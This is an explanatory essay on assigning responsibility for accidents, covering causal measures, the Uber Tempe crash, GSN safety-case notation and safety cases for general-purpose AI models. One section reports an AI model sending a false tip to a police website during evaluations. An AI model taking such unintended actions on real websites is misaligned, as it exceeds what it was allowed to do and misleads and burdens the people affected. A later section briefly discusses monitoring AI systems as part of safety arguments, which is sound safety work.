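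Forward and strategic responsibility are closely connected. Baier, Funke and Majumdar prove that a group can rule out a harm from the start if and only if its members have the power and knowledge to prevent it at some point in every course of events that leads to it. The proof assumes that players remember their own moves and that group members share what they know. The second assumption is optimistic for a real organisation, since the test-car company, for example, might know that the braking is off but never tell the driver.

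### Accountability as a pattern of causes

In *Designing Accountable Systems*, Kacianka and Pretschner (2021) use structural causal models to check whether a design allows anyone to be accountable. They argue that an actor must have some influence on an outcome to be accountable for it, but that influence alone is not enough. They therefore translate definitions of accountability from the social sciences into patterns of arrows and look for these patterns in a model of the system.

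The political scientist Staffan Lindberg, for example, defines accountability as a relationship between an agent who has power over something and a principal who can demand an explanation. In the corresponding pattern, one arrow runs from the agent's action to its effect, possibly through a machine, and another runs from the action to the principal. A RACI chart requires a larger pattern, with extra places for the accountable person who instructs the agent and for the people the agent consults or informs. Kacianka and Pretschner's model of a car lacks these places, so it cannot satisfy the RACI definition.

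Kacianka and Pretschner apply the method to a simplified model of the Tempe crash with three possible agents: Uber, the safety driver and Volvo, which made the car. In one design, the driver can take over at any time. In another, the machine moderates what the driver does, and in a third, the driver has no influence. The third design makes accountability clearest because only Uber is left as an agent. But they observe that manufacturers may prefer to keep a human involved, because the system can then make wrong decisions without the manufacturer being clearly accountable.

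Their model of the crash is less convincing. It uses a single variable for Uber's influence on both the software and the emergency brake. Whenever Uber disables the brake, the software steers the car away from the pedestrian, so the model cannot represent a crash in which Uber had disabled the brake and the software also failed. The model also lets the driver prevent the crash without a warning. In their worked example, Uber, Volvo and the driver could each have prevented the crash alone, which would give each of them a Shapley share of 1/3. The test-car driver, who needs a warning, gets half that share.

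### What the numbers leave out

None of these measures accounts for duties. Suppose the test car hits a pedestrian and the modeller adds the pedestrian's decision to cross the road. The pedestrian could have prevented the collision by staying on the pavement, so Chockler and Halpern's measure gives the pedestrian a degree of 1, the same as the company. The Shapley shares become 5/12 for the pedestrian, 5/12 for the braking, and 1/12 each for the warning and the driver. Both measures therefore give crossing a road the same score as switching off a safety system.

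*Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) describes a refined definition of cause that takes account of what is normal, since this affects what people regard as a cause. The refined definition could help to distinguish the pedestrian from the company, but the modeller would first have to decide what counts as normal, and that involves the same duties that the original calculation left out.

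Fairness in the mathematical sense can also conflict with ordinary ideas of fairness. In Mu and Najib's example, the second car has a smaller share of responsibility because it is worse at stopping. If its owner had fitted worn tyres, its share would be smaller still. Mu and Najib state that they are not trying to formalise moral responsibility. Chockler and Halpern note that the law may reject fractions altogether, since under a standard principle of American tort law, a second wrongdoer does not reduce the responsibility of the first.

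The choice of variables matters as much as the choice of measure. In a standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw stones at a bottle, and Suzy's stone gets there first. In a simple model with one variable for each throw, both have a degree of responsibility of 1/2. If the modeller adds variables for which stone hits the bottle, Suzy's degree is 1 and Billy's is 0. Baier, Funke and Majumdar object to the second result, arguing that if Suzy and Billy were assassins who fired at the same person, people would hold both responsible, whichever bullet arrived first.

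The same problem arises when a modeller divides a company into people, because the company's total share can change even though the car and the crash stay the same. Suppose two managers decide whether to switch off the test car's braking. If both have to agree, each manager's Shapley share is 5/12, and the company's total rises from 2/3 to 5/6. If either manager can switch off the braking alone and both decide to do so, each gets 1/4 and the company's total falls to 1/2.

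A team that uses these measures should therefore repeat the calculation with several reasonable models and look for results that do not change. In every version of the test-car crash above, no actor has a larger share than the company, so this ranking is more reliable than any of the fractions.

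## Tracing responsibility after an accident

A formula can show which failure mattered most in a crash, but it leaves out what people were supposed to do. Porter and colleagues include these duties by tracing responsibility in stages. Investigators choose an occurrence, map its causes and add the roles that people and institutions held. They then test for legal liability and, finally, for moral responsibility.

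### The steps and their conditions

The investigators have to choose an occurrence because one accident can have several consequences. If two ships collide, sailors may die and fuel may leak into the sea. The actors who could have prevented the deaths may not be the ones who could have contained the fuel.

Analysts can look for causes with the NESS ("necessary element of a sufficient set") test. They find a set of conditions that was enough to produce the occurrence, remove the suspected cause, and ask whether the remaining conditions would still have been enough. If not, the condition they removed is a cause.

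The test can mislead if two things have a common cause. Suppose pressure to finish quickly leads a company to skip a risk assessment and cut staff. The two will occur together even if neither causes the other. Porter and colleagues suggest asking in such cases whether the effect would have changed if the supposed cause had been different.

The investigators then add each actor's tasks and duties, and check whether the roles were clear, appropriate, achievable and free of conflict. These answers matter again later, because an actor with an impossible task may have had no real choice. Porter and colleagues also allow investigators to start with roles and add causes afterwards.

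The conditions for legal liability vary between countries and between types of law. Porter and colleagues describe the common law, which applies in England, the United States and India, among other places. To win a claim for negligence, the injured party has to show that:

- the defendant owed them a duty of care;
- the defendant breached it, by falling below the standard of a reasonable person doing the same job;
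- the breach caused the harm;
- the harm was of a kind that the duty covers.

A crime usually requires both prohibited conduct (*actus reus*) and a guilty state of mind (*mens rea*), such as intention, recklessness or knowledge.

To judge moral responsibility, investigators first ask whether the occurrence is attributable to the actor. This requires that the actor was a cause of it, could in practice have chosen otherwise (the control condition), and could have foreseen the consequences (the knowledge condition). A driver who faints without warning fails the control condition, while one whose brakes fail because of a mechanic's hidden mistake fails the knowledge condition. An actor is accountable, and so deserves blame, only if they also fell short of a moral duty or of the care and respect that people generally expect from one another.

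### Why no sense is enough on its own

Some senses of responsibility depend on others, and these dependencies determine the order of the steps. The examples in the last column use the test car.

| Sense | Necessary for | Why it is not sufficient |
|---|---|---|
| Causal responsibility | Legal liability and attributability | The warning system is a cause of the crash, but cannot be liable or morally responsible |
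| Legal duty | Legal liability | The driver has a duty to drive carefully, but may have fulfilled it |
| Attributability | Accountability | The driver may have swerved into a parked car to avoid a child |
| Moral duty or general moral standard | Accountability | The company may have broken a duty without causing this particular crash |

Porter and colleagues describe a role as a kind of responsibility to cause or prevent certain things. So after investigators find the person whose job it was, they still need to establish whether that person did the job properly and, if not, whether the failure affected the outcome.

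The table fits negligence and ordinary crimes better than it fits the law as a whole. An employer can be vicariously liable for an employee's negligence without having contributed to the harm, as *What's my role?* accepts. A manufacturer can be strictly liable for a defective product without having been careless, and some regulatory offences require no guilty state of mind. Investigators who find no fault should therefore ask a lawyer whether the actor is still liable.

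### The crash in Tempe

The fullest account of the 2018 crash is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the accident report of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). The NTSB investigates accidents to prevent more of them. It does not assign fault, and federal law forbids the use of its reports as evidence in civil claims for damages.

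Uber had fitted a Volvo SUV with its own automated driving system, which was still under development. On the evening of 18 March, the car was driving itself along a road in Tempe at about 45 miles per hour. Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across the road at a place without a crosswalk. The car's records show what happened next:

| Seconds before impact | Automated driving system | Safety driver |
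|---|---|---|
| About 6 | | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "other" and "vehicle" | |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle | |
| 1.5 | Returns to "other" and plans to steer around her | |
| 1.2 | Predicts a collision, but holds back braking for one second | |
| About 1 | | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | |
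| 0.02 | | Begins to steer, at 39 miles per hour |

Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the record of where Herzberg had been, so it could not detect that she was crossing. Its designers had also not accounted for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk. Uber included the one-second pause deliberately because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently, and it relied on the driver to deal with real emergencies. After the pause, the system would brake hard only if this could still prevent the collision, not just to make the impact less severe.

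Uber had also switched off Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking while its system was driving. The two systems' radars risked interfering with each other, and the car's brakes had no way to prioritise between their commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. Its braking avoided her in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, also reconstructed the crash on a closed course, where a standard Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

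The driver's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34 per cent of the time looking down towards where she had put the phone. She told investigators that she had been attending to the car's tablet just before the crash, but its records showed no interaction. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash.

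Unlike the driver of the test car, who can help only after a timely warning, an attentive driver in Tempe would probably have avoided the collision without one. Correcting either the driver's inattention or the disabled braking would probably have saved Herzberg, so both easily pass the NESS test.

The NTSB named the driver's failure to monitor the road as the "probable cause". It listed as contributing factors Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of drivers and failure to guard against their overconfidence in the automation, along with Herzberg's crossing and Arizona's lax oversight of testing. The York notation does not rank causes in this way, so it shows Uber's decisions as visibly as the driver's phone use.

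### The planned model and the changed labels

The York researchers diagrammed responsibility in the Tempe crash twice, in *What's my role?* (2023) and in the 2025 paper by Ryan and colleagues. In both planned models, Uber had a moral duty to maintain a just safety culture. It also had the tasks of analysing risks, developing the driving system, and training and monitoring the driver. The driving system had to warn of a collision, and the driver had to watch for danger and intervene.

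After adding guidewords for the failures, the researchers changed the labels on the arrows. The main changes were:

| Occurrence | Planned label | 2023 label | 2025 label |
|---|---|---|---|
| (Insufficient) just safety culture, by Uber | Moral duty | Attributability | Answerability |
| (Insufficient) risk analysis, by Uber | Task | Causal responsibility | Answerability |
| (Late) collision warning*, by the driving system | Task | Causal responsibility | Causal responsibility |
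| (Insufficient) monitoring of the road, by the driver | Task | Accountability | Answerability |
| (Late) intervention, by the driver | Task | Accountability | Answerability |
| Endangerment, by the driver | Not in the model | Criminal liability | Criminal liability |
| Crossing the road, by Herzberg | Not in the model as her own act | Not in the model | Causal responsibility |

In the 2023 model, the driver is the only actor who deserves blame, so a diagram meant to expose liability sinks makes the driver look like one. Uber is the author of its poor safety culture but only a cause of the inadequate risk analysis. The researchers chose the weaker label because staff had worked under great pressure to deliver and felt discouraged from raising safety concerns, so the analysis was arguably not voluntary. This is a good reason to excuse an individual engineer but a poor reason to excuse Uber,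 because the pressure came at least partly from inside the company.

The 2025 model corrects this by making both Uber and the driver answerable. Uber's staff can still cite the pressure they were under, but as a reason that others can judge. However, "answerability" no longer distinguishes good reasons from bad ones. The driver would have to explain why a television show was on, and Uber its risk analysis, but the diagram does not show whose explanation is worse. To determine that, investigators have to examine the conditions for accountability.

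Adding Herzberg makes the causal picture more complete. The 2023 paper listed her behaviour as a cause in a table but left her out of the diagram. Ryan and colleagues say that she would have been answerable if she had survived. Her death means that nobody can ask her for her reasons, but whether it would have been fair to ask depends on what she could see and control, not on whether she survived. The NTSB found that the car's headlights would have been visible to her, but also that methamphetamine may have impaired her perception and judgement. "Causal responsibility" is therefore a sensible label, though not for the reason Ryan and colleagues give.

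The model could include still more causes. The median strip beside the crash site had a decorative brick surface that looked like a path, although there were signs against crossing there. The city replaced the bricks with rocks after the crash. The NTSB could not determine how Herzberg had reached the median and did not list the bricks as a factor, so nobody knows whether the bricks would pass the NESS test.

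### Who meets the conditions for blame

Neither York paper checks whether the driver and Uber meet all the conditions for accountability that Porter and colleagues later set out. The NTSB's findings make that check possible.

The driver was trained, had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode and had a clear view of Herzberg. She could have put the phone away, so she meets the control condition. She also meets the knowledge condition, because Uber banned phones at the wheel and its training covered pedestrians who step into the road. Watching a show while in charge of a test car falls well short of the care others can expect.

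The driver has some defence. The NTSB cites research showing that people are very poor at monitoring automation, and get worse as it becomes more reliable. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. Until the autumn before the crash, a second employee had sat beside the driver, but Uber removed this person so that it could run more cars. Staying alert alone for hours may not have been achievable. This would excuse a short lapse of attention more readily than it would excuse watching a television show.

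Uber also had a choice. By December 2018, nine months after the crash, it had changed the frequency of its radars so that Volvo's braking could stay on, put a second person back in the car, and installed a device that chimed if the driver looked away. These changes suggest that Uber could have taken the same precautions earlier. It could also have foreseen the danger. It trained its drivers to expect pedestrians in the middle of the road, yet its software made no allowance for them. In the year before the crash, it had caught 18 drivers breaking the phone rule. But it checked the videos from inside its cars only occasionally, and investigators found no sign that anyone had looked at this driver's videos.

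Uber therefore also meets the conditions for accountability, at least as an institution. The report names no managers, so an outsider cannot check whether any manager meets them. This helps explain why the driver is much easier to blame.

### The legal outcome

Prosecutors announced in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable. The driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment, so no trial examined how far Uber's decisions had contributed to her failure. In the York models, her liability is an arrow to a new box, "endangerment". Under Porter and colleagues' rule that liability is only for consequences, the arrow should point to the fatal collision instead.

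Herzberg's family brought a civil case, which Uber settled out of court without admitting liability. The family could have made a strong argument for negligence. Uber arguably owed a duty of care to people on the roads where it tested its cars, and breached it by removing safeguards without a proper risk assessment. Volvo's simulation suggests that this breach contributed to the death, and being hit by a car is the kind of harm such a duty covers. Uber might have replied that Herzberg crossed unlawfully and that the driver broke company rules. But the driver was its employee, so it might have been vicariously liable for her negligence in any case.

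*What's my role?* records no known legal duty behind Uber's failings, which seems to contradict this. *Safety engineering, role responsibility and lessons from the Uber ATG Tempe Accident* (Ryan Conmy, Porter and Habli, 2023), an earlier version of the same analysis, explains the difference. Its column for legal duties covers only those that the NTSB had listed or that the legal proceedings had raised, so a general duty of care would not appear there.

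Ryan and colleagues regard the settlement as a missed opportunity to test who is liable when an AI system contributes to a death. They point out that a company may settle to avoid setting a precedent and to keep the court from examining its operations closely. A missing liability arrow in a responsibility model can therefore mean either that a court found no liability or that no court considered it. The 2023 table marks Uber's civil liability as "not tested", which is more accurate than leaving it blank.

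### Liability sinks in practice

While the case against the driver was still open, Ryan Conmy and colleagues sorted the NTSB's findings by actor and marked 11 of them as causes of the accident. Six concerned Uber, three regulators and lawmakers, one the driver and one Herzberg. They warn that such a count does not measure how much each actor contributed. The count also depends on how finely the findings are divided. Even so, it contrasts sharply with the criminal case, in which only the driver was prosecuted.

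They also tried a bow-tie diagram, a standard method in aviation and rail. It shows threats on the left, harm on the right, and the barriers that should stop the threats from causing the harm. Uber was responsible for most of the barriers. But the diagram left out the regulators and the pressure from Uber's directors, because it does not show barriers that nobody built. A responsibility model can include an actor who should have done something and did not, if the modeller thinks to include them.

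Porter and colleagues give two reasons why the nearest person ends up liable or blamed. This person is often the easiest to sue, and observers can easily see a failure to step in at the last moment. Madeleine Clare Elish calls the moral version of the problem a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

The same thing can happen without misconduct like the Tempe driver's. Some carmakers require drivers to agree, when they switch on the self-driving mode, to take over immediately when necessary, although there is often too little time to do so. Doctors who follow a wrong recommendation from an AI system may likewise bear all the liability. One study that Porter and colleagues cite therefore advises hospitals to use only AI tools that present information, without recommending a treatment, until lawmakers have revised product liability. This would make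 the doctor's role clearer, but patients would lose any benefit from the recommendations.

### An operator who had lost control

The Tempe driver could have braked at any time. Porter and colleagues use a hypothetical collision at sea to show what changes when the operator cannot intervene. An operator on shore is steering an uncrewed cargo ship and sees that it will hit another vessel. The connection fails before the operator can change course. The ship switches to autonomous mode, but sea salt has covered its poorly maintained cameras, and its collision-avoidance system cannot classify the other vessel in time. The ships collide, and several of the other vessel's crew die.

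The operator was supposed to steer the ship away and did not. But the connection was broken, so the operator could not send the command. The omission therefore fails the control condition and is not attributable to the operator. Porter and colleagues then ask whether the operator could have done anything else, such as warning the other crew, and add this as a separate occurrence. If the operator could have raised the alarm and had a moral duty to do so, the operator may be accountable for failing to raise it, though not for failing to steer.

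The inquiry then moves to the actors who made decisions earlier. The ship's owner could have had the cameras cleaned, and could have foreseen that dirty cameras would make a collision more likely. The manufacturer decided that the collision-avoidance system was safe to install, although no such system can classify every obstacle. It is harder to judge whether the manufacturer could have foreseen a fatal failure.

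The families' lawyers may care more about what they can prove. Tracing the software's mistake to a particular company could be extremely complicated, so they may prefer to sue whoever designed, made or maintained the cameras. In the example, they win a product liability claim against the manufacturer. Dashed lines mark the other possible liabilities, which remain unsettled.

### A false tip to the police

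In July 2026, Anthropic's AI model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026). Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed that its models had taken unintended actions on several real websites.

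The York papers do not discuss this case. The labels below are a new application of their method, based on the public reports:

| Occurrence | Kind | Actor | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sending the false tip | Action* | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Causal responsibility |
| Not preventing the model from sending it | Omission | Anthropic | Causal responsibility; answerability |
| Not detecting the tip sooner | Omission | Anthropic | Answerability |
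| Not informing the police sooner | Omission | Anthropic | Answerability |

The causes investigators identify depend on which occurrence they choose to explain. The later omissions did not cause the tip, which had already gone out, but they were the main causes of the delay, for which the model's behaviour matters much less. The police complaint concerned the delay, so explaining only why the model sent the tip would not address it.

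The delay also needs two separate boxes, one for the time before Anthropic's staff found the tip and one for the time they then took to report it. If they found it late but reported it at once, the weakness was in their monitoring. If they found it early and waited, whoever decided to wait has to explain why.

The company had some control over the tip itself, since it later suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. It is less clear whether it could have foreseen this kind of action, so "answerability" is a safer label than "accountability". Liability is doubtful because the tip seems to have done little harm, and because a crime would normally require a guilty state of mind in a person, whereas Anthropic describes the actions as unintended. This case has no safety driver who could become a liability sink, and the greater risk is that responsibility stays with "Anthropic"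 as a whole and never reaches the people who could improve the monitoring.

### Does tracing causes invite blame?

The York method could undermine the just culture that safety engineers try to maintain. If employees know that investigators will draw an arrow from their names to an accident, and may later relabel that arrow as liability, they have a reason to keep quiet. The organisation then learns less, which makes another accident more likely.

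Porter and colleagues reply that the objection confuses a necessary condition with a sufficient one, and that investigators who avoid discussing causes fail to learn from them. Ryan and colleagues chose answerability over blame partly to address the objection. A model can also protect staff, because an engineer can use it to show they did their job diligently and an operator can use it to point to failures elsewhere.

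This reply is correct about the concepts, but the objection is about how people behave. Employees may understand that a cause is not the same as a fault and still expect a manager or prosecutor to ignore the difference. They would have some reason to expect this, because the York researchers want responsibility models to be part of the safety case and acknowledge that lawyers will use the safety case in court if something goes wrong.

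The NTSB deals with the problem by keeping the two kinds of inquiry apart. A company could similarly have its safety team map only causes and roles, while lawyers map liability in a separate diagram. Staff could then talk to colleagues whose job is not to find someone to punish, though the safety team's diagram might still be used in court, since the federal rule protects only the NTSB's own reports.

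How a company responds to a report probably matters more than the diagram. Uber encouraged its drivers to report their own violations, but its rules allowed it to fire a driver who admitted using a phone at the wheel. After the crash, it began using its new attention monitor to coach drivers, and allowed any employee to ask for a halt to testing over a safety concern. Drivers have less reason to hide a lapse if the usual response is more training.

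## Drawing the argument of a safety case

A responsibility model can show that the test car's driver has to react to warnings, but it gives a reviewer no reason to believe that this makes the car safe. The safety argument has to supply that reason. Engineers can draw that argument in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), with the main claim at the top of the diagram and the evidence at the bottom.

### Six elements and two links

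The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group, which maintains the GSN standard, defines six core elements:

| Element | Shape | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Rectangle | A claim |
| Strategy | Parallelogram | An explanation of how the goals below support the goal above |
| Solution | Circle | A reference to evidence, such as a test report |
| Context | Rounded rectangle | A definition, document or setting that limits the claim |
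| Assumption | Oval with an "A" | A statement that the author relies on without supporting it |
| Justification | Oval with a "J" | A reason for choosing a claim or strategy |

The word "goal" is misleading because a GSN goal is a statement, not an aim. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Goal structuring notation and claim trees* calls for each goal to be a single, unambiguous sentence that is either true or false. For example, "The brakes work in the rain" is a goal, but "brake testing" is not.

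Two kinds of arrow connect the elements. "Supported by" has a solid head and leads down from a claim to whatever supports it. "In context of" has a hollow head and leads sideways to a context, assumption or justification. The arrows must not form a loop, so a claim cannot support itself.

If arrows lead from one goal to two others, the author is claiming that the two together are enough to establish the first. A strategy only explains this step, without changing the claims. Core GSN has no symbol for "or". Reusable templates can offer a choice between goals, but the author has to make that choice before finishing the argument. The test-car company therefore cannot copy its rule "braking, or warning and driver" directly into the diagram, and has to decide which safeguards its case relies on.

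An assumption applies to everything below the element it is attached to, whereas a justification applies only to that element. The working group defines an assumption as "an intentionally unsubstantiated statement". If the author means to support a claim later, the right symbol is a goal with a hollow diamond underneath, so that a reviewer can tell unfinished work from a deliberate assumption.

Older diagrams may also contain a symbol for a stakeholder, such as the contractor who installs the cables. The working group now discourages this symbol because a context element can hold the same information.

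### A GSN argument for the test car

Suppose the company wants to test its car on a public road with automatic emergency braking switched off. The six-step method from Tim Kelly's thesis would lead it through the argument as follows:

1. State the top goal, that the car is acceptably safe to drive on the planned route.
2. Give the basis for this claim, including the route, the maximum speed and the meaning of "acceptably safe".
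3. Choose a strategy, such as dealing with each hazard in turn.
4. Give the basis for the strategy, here a list of hazards and the assumption that the list is complete.
5. Write a goal for each hazard, and repeat the steps for that goal.
6. Once a goal is specific enough, attach the evidence.

The table shows the branch for collisions with pedestrians. The figures are invented.

| Label | Element | Statement | Attached to |
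|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | Goal | The test car is acceptably safe to drive on the planned route | – |
| C1 | Context | Maximum speed 20 metres per second (about 45 mph); automatic emergency braking off | G1 |
| S1 | Strategy | Argue over each hazard on the list | G1 |
| A1 | Assumption | The list contains all credible hazards | S1 |
| G2 | Goal | The car stops before it reaches a pedestrian in its path | S1 |
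| S2 | Strategy | Compare the warning distance with the distance needed to react and brake | G2 |
| J1 | Justification | The emergency braking interferes with the sensors under test, so the driver has to brake | S2 |
| A2 | Assumption | The driver stays attentive | S2 |
| G3 | Goal | The warning sounds at least 60 metres before the pedestrian | S2 |
| Sn1 | Solution | Track tests of the warning system | G3 |
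| G4 | Goal | The driver brakes within 1.5 seconds of the warning | S2 |
| Sn2 | Solution | Reaction tests with the company's drivers | G4 |
| G5 | Goal | The car stops within 25 metres of the driver braking | S2 |
| Sn3 | Solution | Brake test report | G5 |

At 20 metres per second, the car travels 30 metres while the driver reacts and another 25 while it brakes. The total of 55 metres is less than the warning distance of 60, so the car stops with 5 metres to spare.

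The drivers in the reaction tests, however, knew a warning was coming. The tests are therefore weak evidence of how quickly a driver would react after watching an empty road for three hours. Assumption A2 covers this difference, and with the emergency braking off, the whole branch depends on it. The company has provided no evidence for A2, and GSN does not require any.

The company could turn A2 into a goal. It would then need evidence that the driver stays attentive, such as records from a camera that monitors the driver's eyes, and someone would have to collect and check those records. Or it could leave the emergency braking on and write a different branch based on tests of the braking. If those tests were good enough, the claim about pedestrians would no longer depend on the driver.

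An argument can be drawn correctly and still be bad. The working group stresses that using GSN does not establish that a claim is true, and leaves readers to judge whether the claim is adequately supported.

### Recording challenges

To record an objection in GSN, a reviewer draws a dashed "challenges" arrow from counter-evidence or an opposing claim to the part of the argument that seems wrong. Suppose a safety officer finds videos from earlier drives in which drivers look at their phones. The officer adds the videos as a solution that challenges A2. If the team accepts the challenge, it puts a cross over A2 to mark it as defeated.

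The arrow has to point to the part of the argument that the reviewer is challenging. If the company tested the warning system in daylight but plans to drive at night, the test report may still be accurate. The reviewer should then challenge the link between the report and G3 rather than the report. If several goals support a claim together, the reviewer challenges the strategy that combines them.

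A challenge can itself be challenged. For example, the company might reply that it installed an attention monitor after the videos were recorded. If the team finds this convincing, it crosses out the officer's challenge and restores A2.

The notation cannot determine how far a defeat spreads. In one of the standard's examples, a claim survives the loss of one of its three supports, but is less well supported. The test car has no such backup with the emergency braking off, so S2 and G2 fail along with A2.

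Teams may also follow different rules about when to add a cross. Some mark a claim as defeated as soon as someone challenges it, while others examine the challenge first. A finished diagram can contain challenges that the team has accepted as remaining doubts, so a regulator needs to know which rule the team used.

### Modules and contracts

The test-car company may buy its warning system from a supplier that has written its own safety argument. In GSN, each organisation can keep its argument in a separate module. The supplier makes some of its goals public and can hide the rest, for instance to protect trade secrets. The company refers to a public goal with an "away goal", which repeats the supplier's wording and names the module it comes from.

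A GSN contract records how goals in one module support goals in another. It is a table or diagram within the safety case, not a legal agreement. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group recommends four checks:

1. Match each goal that needs support with the goals that provide it.
2. Check that their contexts and assumptions are compatible.
3. Check that every element that one module borrows from another exists there.
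4. Check that the support is sufficient.

In the standard's example, a claim must hold seven days a week, but the supporting argument covers only Monday to Friday. The contract is invalid, however good the weekday evidence is. Similarly, if a supplier vouches for a warning system only in daylight, that assurance cannot support a test drive at night.

The driver's attention is a harder case. The supplier does not employ the driver, so its module will probably assume that the driver is attentive. This is a normal use of the assumption symbol. Adelard, which sells software for drawing safety cases, says the symbol can mark a claim that another party deals with. But the test-car company also only assumes that the driver is attentive. The two assumptions agree, so the contract could pass the second check although neither organisation has any evidence that the driver is attentive. The company should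 therefore ask which of its own goals supports each assumption in a supplier's module.

### Claims-Arguments-Evidence and the metamodel

Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE), the main alternative to GSN, is named after its three main kinds of node. The argument node resembles a GSN strategy, but CAE authors normally put one between a claim and its evidence, whereas GSN lets an author attach a test report directly to a goal. For the test car, a CAE author would have to explain why results from a track apply to a public road, so reviewers could question that explanation as well as the report.

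The Structured Assurance Case Metamodel (SACM) is a common data model for assurance cases, published by the Object Management Group, a standards consortium. Software can use it to exchange arguments written in different notations. The SCSC maps a GSN goal to a claim, and an assumption to a claim labelled "assumed". Software can therefore list every claim the author has left unsupported, including the one about the driver. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *GSN Metamodel Specification* (2021) warns that the two vocabularies differ, since SACM counts the links as elements and GSN does not. The international standard for assurance cases, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2022), mentions CAE, GSN and SACM.

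### York's guidance for machine learning

A machine-learned pedestrian detector needs a more specialised argument than a brake pedal. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) provides reusable GSN patterns for such components. It divides the work into six stages: defining the scope, setting safety requirements, managing the data, training the model, verifying it and deploying it. The team builds part of the argument at each stage and may have to return to an earlier one, for example to get better data or change a requirement if the detector fails verification.

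One of their examples shows how engineers translate a requirement for the car into one for the model. The car's engineers require the detector to identify pedestrians on or near a crossing, in their correct position, when the car is 50 metres away. The machine-learning engineers turn this into a requirement about the boxes the model draws around people in an image. No box may be more than 10 per cent larger, in any dimension, than the smallest box that contains the whole pedestrian. They can measure this on test images, which they could not do with the original wording.

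The top claim in AMLAS is that the component meets its share of the system's safety requirements in a defined environment. A strategy divides the argument into development and deployment. Assumption A1.1 is that the engineers have defined those requirements correctly, and evidence for it belongs in the safety case for the whole system.

Before this argument begins, the team sets the component's requirements. Hawkins and colleagues tell the team to consider at that stage whether a human will supervise the component or take over if it fails, and to allow for automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much. The component's own argument, however, does not show the human's contribution, which falls under A1.1.

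For the test car, the company chose a warning distance of 60 metres because it expected the driver to brake within 1.5 seconds. If a distracted driver takes 3 seconds, the car needs 85 metres to stop. It would then hit the pedestrian even if the detector met its requirement and the supplier had a flawless AMLAS argument to show it.

### Arguments about the whole system

*Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments* (SACE), a companion method from the York researchers, provides argument patterns for the whole autonomous system. These cover its operating setting, the hazardous situations it may meet and its behaviour if it leaves the intended setting. A team can include the safety driver in the description of that setting and add goals about how the driver takes over. The main claim is still about the system, so the team has to decide whether to support its expectations of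 the driver or only assume them.

York's BIG ("balanced, integrated and grounded") argument is broader still. In *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025), Habli and colleagues place SACE and AMLAS within an argument that also covers ethical concerns such as privacy and fairness. They intend it for general-purpose AI as well as specialised systems. People appear near the top, as those who benefit from the system or bear its risks, so a pedestrian who never agreed to take part in a test drive has a place in the argument. But these roles don't show who has a duty to reduce the risks, and the company would still have to state who monitors the driver.

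### Safety cases for general-purpose models

The company can describe its car's route and top speed, but the developer of a general-purpose AI model cannot list everything people will do with it. Since 2024, researchers have nevertheless tried to write safety cases for such models, mostly about catastrophic risks.

*Safety Cases* (2024), an influential early proposal, divides the possible arguments into four types. A developer can argue that the system cannot cause a catastrophe, that other measures would prevent one, that the system will behave well even though it could cause harm, or that trustworthy AI advisers consider it safe. The paper gives sixteen examples and rates each for how practical it is, how much confidence it could provide and how well it would work for very powerful systems. None receives full marks on all three. Monitoring the system and requiring it to reason in a form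 that people can read are among the best. Monitoring implies that somebody responds to an alarm, but the four types concern what the AI can do and how it behaves, not who has which duties.

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) develops the first type for cyberattacks. The developer describes ways attackers could use the model, designs tasks that stand in for the steps of an attack, and tests whether the model can help with them. People appear in this argument as potential attackers, but the employees who choose the tests and judge the results are not part of the threat, so their duties are easy to leave out.

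The template uses CAE. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, criticise the template for supporting one claim, that the system poses no risk of novel cyberattack, directly with evidence. GSN would allow such a direct link, but their objection is sound for a claim this broad. A model may fail the test tasks and still help with an attack the developer did not think of. The developer needs to explain why the tasks cover the attacks that matter.

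*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) sorts the claims in this kind of safety case into three types: direct claims that a system is safe, claims that it is safe under certain constraints, and claims that base its safety on its capabilities. All three are about the system, so an author who wants to include duties has to put them in the supporting argument or the context.

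Feakins and colleagues object more broadly that most safety cases for general-purpose models concentrate on the moment of deployment, when the developer tests a finished model and finds no serious problem. Aviation engineers, by contrast, justify an aircraft's safety by the decisions they made throughout its design. They also test how engines withstand bird strikes, but nobody would accept an aircraft only because it had not crashed during testing. A safety case should therefore begin before training and continue until the developer retires the model. It might explain, for example, how the developer changed the training to limit what the model can do with chemical or biological weapons.

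Such an argument can include more about people, because managers and engineers make these decisions. Feakins and colleagues disagree with an earlier paper by Hilton and colleagues, which they read as implying that arguments about organisation and training culture matter only for less capable systems. They suggest that a more capable system is more likely to need a safe organisation around it. This seems right, because someone still has to notice a worrying test result and stop the release, and with a powerful model the consequences may be harder to undo if nobody does.

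### What developers and governments require

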